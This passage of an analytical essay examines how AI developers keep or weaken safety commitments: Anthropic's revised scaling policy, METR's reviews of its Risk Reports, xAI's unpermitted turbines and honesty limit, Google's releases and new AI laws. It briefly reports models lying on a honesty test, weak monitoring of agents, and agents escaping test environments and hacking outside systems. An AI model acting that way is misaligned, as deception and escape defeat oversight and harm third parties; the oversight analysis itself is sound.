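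Version 2.2 followed in May 2025 and relaxed the ASL-3 security standard just as Anthropic first had to meet it for a model. The standard no longer required Anthropic to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that few employees could steal a model and that the larger danger came from many users getting past the safeguards.

### What changed in version 3.0

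Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says of the measures it recommends for every developer, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

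| A model's abilities or use | What Anthropic plans whatever others do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more harm than covid-19 | Extend those protections to more uses; advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
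| Has enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that it will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research | Complete a list of security, monitoring and testing projects; publish reports with outside review | A strong argument covering attackers, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

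The "much stronger security" is roughly level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop governments from stealing a model. Anthropic had previously presented security of this kind as something it would put in place by itself.

Anthropic also removed other requirements. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a single higher one, the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing looks convenient, though Anthropic had already published a report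 on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and staff had been discussing a new kind of policy since at least January 2025.

In return, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its released models and from any unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. By April it had met two of them. The goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to meet it.

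Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the research threshold and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in Anthropic.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a model above the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, so a narrow lead would not be enough. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them, so a single careless competitor would keep this condition from being met. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others fell short, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs.

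### The case against pausing alone

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under this argument, if the most careful developer stops, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models or influence the industry.

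Whether it helps for one company to pause alone depends on how much its presence improves other companies' conduct. Suppose Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, while its research and example reduce the risk from its competitors by 3 points. If it stopped and lost that influence, the total risk would rise by 1 point. If its influence reduced their risk by only 1 point, stopping would lower the total by 1 point. Nobody can measure either number, and the company estimating them would lose out by pausing.

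Anthropic's second argument is that the thresholds proved too vague to persuade anyone else to act. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so Anthropic can no longer show that the risk is low, but these results don't show that it is high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models appear before such trials finish. Meanwhile, governments moved slowly. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

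Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a good argument for separating the measurement of risk from the penalty for it. Some of the incentive remains, however, because crossing the research threshold can still make outside review compulsory.

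Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the promise and explaining why was better than the two alternatives they saw, which were keeping it and falling behind, or formally keeping it but using the exception. They had never thought a pause very likely. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or the board's consent before it releases its most capable models.

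### What the promise had been worth

The main objection is that a safety commitment is only useful if it holds when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz says Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on, and writes, "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He accepts, though, that Anthropic should not pause simply because it once said it would, and credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule.

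There is good evidence that people relied on the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Semafor quotes a board member using the same image in 2026 to describe what the new policy avoids. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, conceded that many staff, himself included, had made the early promises sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He also accepted that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

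The exception in the old policy is only a partial defence of the rewrite. Anthropic had always reserved the right to respond to reckless competitors and to amend the policy. But to use the exception, it would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act. Under version 3.0, it can pass a threshold before any competitor does.

Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Mowshowitz shares that worry. He also expects Anthropic to release models almost regardless of which safeguards are available, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever accepts a long and costly pause.

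So far the evidence is thin. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after models misbehaved in 2026. This shows that Anthropic will give up some speed without a rule requiring it, but the slowdown was much less than the pause that would prove Mowshowitz wrong. OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before version 3.0, so Anthropic did not start that trend.

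Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change in October 2026 as necessary flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his reply, in which he listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and the delayed release of its Mythos model. These decisions are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than any policy document, but they are less useful for predicting what the company will do next year, perhaps under different managers or with less money.

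### Who can change the rules

Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever its board agrees, whereas only the FCA could change the limits that Monzo and Starling broke. The main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold it accountable and which appoints some of its directors. The chief executive shares day-to-day decisions with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

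| Decision | Who makes it | The Trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Gives advice |
| Approving a Risk Report and any release that depends on it | The chief executive and the officer | Receives the decision afterwards |
| Going ahead largely because other developers' models are dangerous anyway | The same two, with the board's approval | Must also approve |
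| Choosing outside reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Must approve, since April 2026 |
| Ordering an outside review that the policy does not otherwise require | The Trust | Can insist on one, since April 2026 |

The Trust can therefore veto who checks Anthropic's work, but not the rules they check it against. Its directors could vote against a change to the rules, which gives it some indirect influence. Given the Trust's members and its record so far, Mowshowitz doubts that it would use its powers against the company.

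Anthropic revised the policy four times in less than five months. In version 3.1, in April, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so. In version 3.2, also in April, it gave the Trust its powers over outside review. In May, it redefined the threshold for new biological weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes two changes that affect outsiders' ability to hold the company to account. Fully unredacted Risk Reports used to go to all staff with regular clearance and now go to at least 200 employees. Staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version instead. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it means fewer people could notice if the public version is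 misleading.

The other change concerns the research threshold, which Anthropic had already revised in April. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if a normal year brings improvements equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, a year at double speed has to bring two years' worth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. The threshold also doesn't count as crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. This exclusion makes sense because Anthropic wants to detect a runaway acceleration, but the company is repeatedly adjusting a threshold that its models are approaching.

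### METR checks the Risk Reports

Anthropic invited outside reviews before its policy required any. The main reviewer has been METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this rating.

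The second report came out in August and ran to 186 pages. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected protection against chemical and biological weapons, the area where Anthropic had retained its firmest promise. Rewriting the policy did not cause this failure; as at the two banks, the company had accepted a requirement and took months to notice that its software did not meet it.

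The report disclosed other embarrassing facts, including that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had worked without monitoring and that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Mowshowitz acknowledged in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been too sceptical of Risk Reports. These disclosures count in favour of version 3.0, since a company that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to publish them.

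In October METR reviewed the section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public.

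A reassurance based on what models cannot do stops holding as they improve, so this was a much weaker endorsement than the shared word "low" suggests. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic had already announced, on 15 October, that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

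METR published two further reports on 5 November, both drawing on extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to keep competitors from learning how to speed up their own work. That concern is legitimate, and METR was allowed to describe the kinds of evidence removed, but readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, as they previously had to take Anthropic's.

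### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, the month after the second Risk Report. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. The same issue reports that Hubinger, by then head of alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models to be low-risk but gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the risk of extinction within a decade.

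Hubinger's two judgements are compatible. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he had already described most current models as fairly well aligned and said he was very worried about future ones. But the two judgements show a weakness in relying on Risk Reports. Each report mostly assesses existing models, so Anthropic could truthfully rate every model low-risk until shortly before it built a higher-risk one. The old thresholds were supposed to prevent this by setting out in advance what had to be ready before the company went further.

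When version 3.0 appeared, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new transparency but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Anthropic's risk rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low" in six months, and no rating, however high, would by itself require the company to stop.

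## AI developers under permits, laws and public pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own safety policies, but AI developers also have to obey the law. xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the chatbot Grok, may have broken the law by powering data centres near Memphis with dozens of gas turbines that had no air permits. The case resembles Uber's launches in new cities, except that local regulators supported xAI from the start.

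### Gas turbines without permits

The Clean Air Act, America's main air pollution law, generally requires a permit before anyone builds or runs a large stationary source of pollution. xAI began building its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in spring 2024. A year later the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images of more than 30 turbines running there without permits. TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* puts the eventual total at 35, and reports that xAI relied on a local rule that let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit. County officials agreed that the turbines did not need permits. In July 2025 the county granted permits for 15 turbines, and xAI eventually removed the unpermitted ones.

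In August 2025 xAI started running 18 more turbines, mounted on trailers, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. They powered its second data centre, Colossus 2, and xAI quickly added more.

| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 |
| December 2025 | 27 |
| May 2026 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 69 |

xAI did not tell the state before adding turbines, according to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) said it did not have to. Not all the turbines ran at once. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation using a thermal camera on a drone, found 15 of the 27 operating in late January 2026.

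*xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes the company sound more secretive than the evidence shows. xAI gave the lower figure, 27, in January, when it was probably accurate. By June, the number in court filings was already 57.

The plant is about half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to a lawsuit against xAI. These gases cause smog and can harm people's lungs. Nobody has established how much the turbines actually emitted.

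### What the regulators told xAI

xAI's best defence is that it asked first. In July 2025 MDEQ told the company that the turbines would need no permit because they were "mobile", being on trailers, and "temporary", meaning that each would stay for less than 12 months. Zenefits had no such assurance.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) interpreted the law differently. In a rule published in January 2026, it confirmed that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources, and warned that exempting them "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". MDEQ told Floodlight that the rule did not change its decision under state law.

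The EPA did not act on its own interpretation. When Floodlight asked about xAI, an EPA spokesperson replied that state or local authorities were responsible for approving turbines. In a letter published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, called the lack of enforcement "alarming". He also quoted Brent Mayo, an xAI manager, who had said in July 2025 that the company would copy and paste what it had done at Colossus 1. Mayo's remark is weaker evidence of a plan to avoid permits than it sounds, because the newspaper that reported it noted in its headline that he had not explained how the new site would get its power.

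The January rule was also more favourable to data centres than its warning suggests. The law firm Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) explains that the EPA created a separate category for turbines used for less than 24 months. The agency also thought it might regulate portable turbines as mobile sources, but that would take another rule. xAI was therefore relying on an exemption that federal regulators had not yet created, though they might later.

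MDEQ's reasoning looks strained even by its own standards. An exemption for temporary machines makes sense for a generator on a building site, but xAI kept adding turbines to supply a data centre until a permanent power plant was ready. On 30 July 2026 the agency ordered xAI to retire all 69 turbines in stages by 14 July 2027. By then the site will have used turbines classed as temporary for almost two years. MDEQ also let 13 of them run past the 12-month limit on which it had based the exemption, because the permanent turbines were late. xAI had shut down 11 turbines by the end of August, according to Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*.

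### The lawsuit that regulators did not bring

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters if they first give 60 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reported that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed such a suit on 14 April 2026. The NAACP asked the court to impose pollution controls and penalties, and in May it asked for the turbines to be halted immediately while the case continued. Residents brought a separate class action over the noise.

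The federal government then took xAI's side. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a senior Pentagon official wanted the court to dismiss the case. The governor cited xAI's $20 billion investment in the state. The Pentagon official said the armed forces relied on a version of Grok and had used it in recent attacks on Iran.

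The Justice Department argued that only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce the law, but Judge Debra Brown rejected this on 19 October. She found no "fairly possible" interpretation of the Act that would let the government end a citizen's suit by itself, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Eleven days later, Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that MDEQ had told xAI its position, but held that the court did not have to follow it and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

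This undermines xAI's main defence, but the court has not made a final ruling that the company broke the law. The request to halt the turbines was still undecided on 20 October (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). Meanwhile, the permanent plant is going ahead. In November, a state board upheld the permit for its 41 turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

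The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a violation lasting a year. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the penalty for a year could reach $1.2 billion, or 6 per cent of what xAI is investing in Mississippi.

xAI's conduct looks more like Uber's public launches than like Greyball. xAI operated in the open, with the state's approval, and got permits for a permanent plant once the data centre was already running. If the final ruling goes against it, the company will have broken the law on the advice of a regulator. That makes it less blameworthy, but people living nearby had to breathe the same air either way.

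### xAI's late safety framework

xAI has also been late with a promise about AI itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. It then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The fuller version came out in August, three months after that deadline and six months after the one set in Seoul.

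The new framework set an unusually clear limit by saying that xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing software. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a model that acts for its user, because such a model can do more damage unsupervised. Even if xAI had a good reason to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into the framework.

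A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, one percentage point within the limit. So narrow a pass is weak evidence about whether the model was honest enough. The model may have really improved, or xAI may have worked on it until it just passed.

### When a model counts as released

Google's dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was also about what a promise covered. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on the abilities, limitations and safety testing of significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without such a report. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model but considered the release "experimental" (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). Google published a short report about three weeks after the launch and a longer one in late April.

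In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (TIME, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, 2025). Google said it was keeping its promises. Its promise to the White House set no deadline for a report, so Google had some room to argue that it was merely slow. But within days of the launch, anyone could use the model for free. An experimental label does not make a model safer for its users, and a report published weeks later cannot help them decide whether to use the model.

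A similar disagreement arose in February 2026 over Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. Google's framework required new safety tests after a "material increase in performance". An update to Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier tests therefore applied. It later added that it had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible but unproven. Google's second answer suggests it had done the testing but not published it.

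### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight promises they had made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting models from theft, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Security was probably better than these scores suggest, because a company with good security may have sound reasons not to describe it, but the public had almost no way of checking whether companies had kept this promise.

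The Seoul commitments are easier to check, since a company either publishes a framework or does not. The Midas Project (2025) announced just after the Paris deadline that companies had fallen short. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR also compared what the 12 documents contained:

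| What the framework includes | Frameworks, out of 12 | In xAI's? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to limit misuse of released models | 12 | Yes |
| Ways of holding the company to account | 12 | Yes |
| Levels of dangerous ability that require new safeguards | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 | Yes |
| When or how often to test | 9 | No |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | No |
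| Steps to make sure tests do not underestimate a model | 7 | No |

AI developers' public pledges describe precautions more often than they include terms that could interrupt the company's work. METR counted eight companies with conditions for stopping development. Two months later, one of them, Anthropic, dropped its main promise to pause.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, but it is a fair one because several of these companies warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe. The study graded only what the companies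 promised, so a company that wrote a strong framework and ignored it would still score well.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies in six areas. Anthropic came first in every area but received only a C+ overall. OpenAI also received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies a D or D−. The index marked Anthropic down for leaving out an experiment on how much its models help people carry out dangerous tasks, and for starting to train on users' conversations by default. It also gave Anthropic credit for supporting California's AI safety law, although that support is better evidence of the company's politics than of its models' safety. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, so readers may want to discount that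 part of the grade.

### Promises that became law

Three laws now give some of these promises legal force.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents | Much the same | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most powerful models; secure them; report serious incidents |
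| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on severe risks | No section of its own | Yes, under the EU's general whistleblower law |
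| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. The law forbids them to make misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A company may not punish staff who work on such risks for reporting a danger to the authorities. The company must also provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns internally, and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done.

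Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but it can openly weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even encourage companies to promise less. Gallagher points out that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, then published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it just before the law took effect. That document defines risk levels but ties no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI also complies through a separate document.

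The EU is harder to satisfy with a document that lacks substance. Companies can sign its code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they have to decide in advance what would count as more dangerous.

The maximum fines also differ. Anthropic was reportedly earning revenue at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a $1 million fine under SB 53 would equal less than half an hour's revenue, while 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $600 million. The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

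### Official inquiries and an unofficial licence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI developers under a much older law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency is using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. This power matters for voluntary promises because a company that tells customers it has a safeguard it lacks may be deceiving them, even if no law required the safeguard. The power is less useful against a company that announces in advance that it will withdraw a promise.

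Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations into the same two companies as early as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), an article on The Next Web, says some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, which could be an obstacle for the Commission. If the lawyers are right, the law has a serious gap, because the models in these incidents did harm before they were released.

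The US government has also started to control some releases directly, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes. In June a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" that would let officials examine the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licence. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

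The Trump administration's AI testing framework is voluntary, but a company can hardly refuse to take part, as was true of the limits that Britain's financial regulator agreed with Monzo and Starling. The regulator gave the banks a written list of customers to turn away and later published how they had broken the limits. US officials, however, would not disclose how their framework worked, The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it holds every developer to the same standard. The US government may also find it hard to be strict with a company whose models it uses, since it defended xAI's turbines partly because it depends on Grok.

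Anthropic has drafted a federal AI safety bill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), also on The Next Web, reports that safety campaigners considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. California suspended Cruise's driverless taxis without needing a court's permission, and a regulator that had to meet Anthropic's standard would often act too late. The draft also let people evaluate models without a licence, which could attract quick, favourable reviewers like those Delve's customers allegedly got. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

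### How AI developers differ from the earlier companies

AI developers are probably more likely than the earlier companies to weaken a safety rule openly or interpret it in their own favour, and less likely to hide a breach for years.

AI developers write many of the rules they are meant to follow. Zenefits had to get round California's training rule, whereas xAI could decide that its own limit on lying did not apply to a coding model. There is a reasonable argument for letting developers write the rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst cited by Gallagher, thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the technical details, but points out that an independent board, rather than the companies themselves, writes American accounting standards under the supervision of the securities regulator.

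Safeguards are also more likely to erode because severe harm is rare. Suppose that each time a company releases a model without proper safeguards, there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster. After ten such releases, there is still a 90 per cent chance that no disaster has happened. Managers could easily conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary, as NASA's engineers did before the Challenger disaster. If a disaster does happen, no fine can undo it, and the company may be unable to pay for the damage.

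Uncertain test results make it harder to stop a launch. Anyone could check a Zenefits salesperson's licence in a state database, but even an AI developer may not know whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. When the evidence is unclear and a launch date is close, people who want to launch can find an interpretation that allows it. Uncertainty can also lead to caution. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have applied stronger safeguards to a model without proof that it needed them, though they were free not to.

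Openness, however, makes a secret breach harder to sustain, as long as companies keep publishing. AI developers publish a great deal about their models, and groups such as METR and the Midas Project compare it with what the companies promised. Portland took 27 months to learn about Greyball, whereas xAI itself published the score that put Grok Code Fast 1 over its limit, though this openness did not stop it from releasing the model.

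AI developers' own staff may be the best protection against rule-breaking. Zenefits had no compliance department for years, while the leading AI developers employ many people to work on safety, some of whom joined because they feared what the technology could do. Kokotajlo and Robinson publicly criticised OpenAI after leaving, and Coxon did the same after leaving Anthropic. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so companies have reason to listen to them, and SB 53 now protects some employees who go to the authorities.

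But outspoken staff cannot stop a release without the authority to do so, and each one who resigns in protest leaves fewer critics inside. Employees also do not always use their power to push for caution; at OpenAI in 2023, they used it to bring back Altman.
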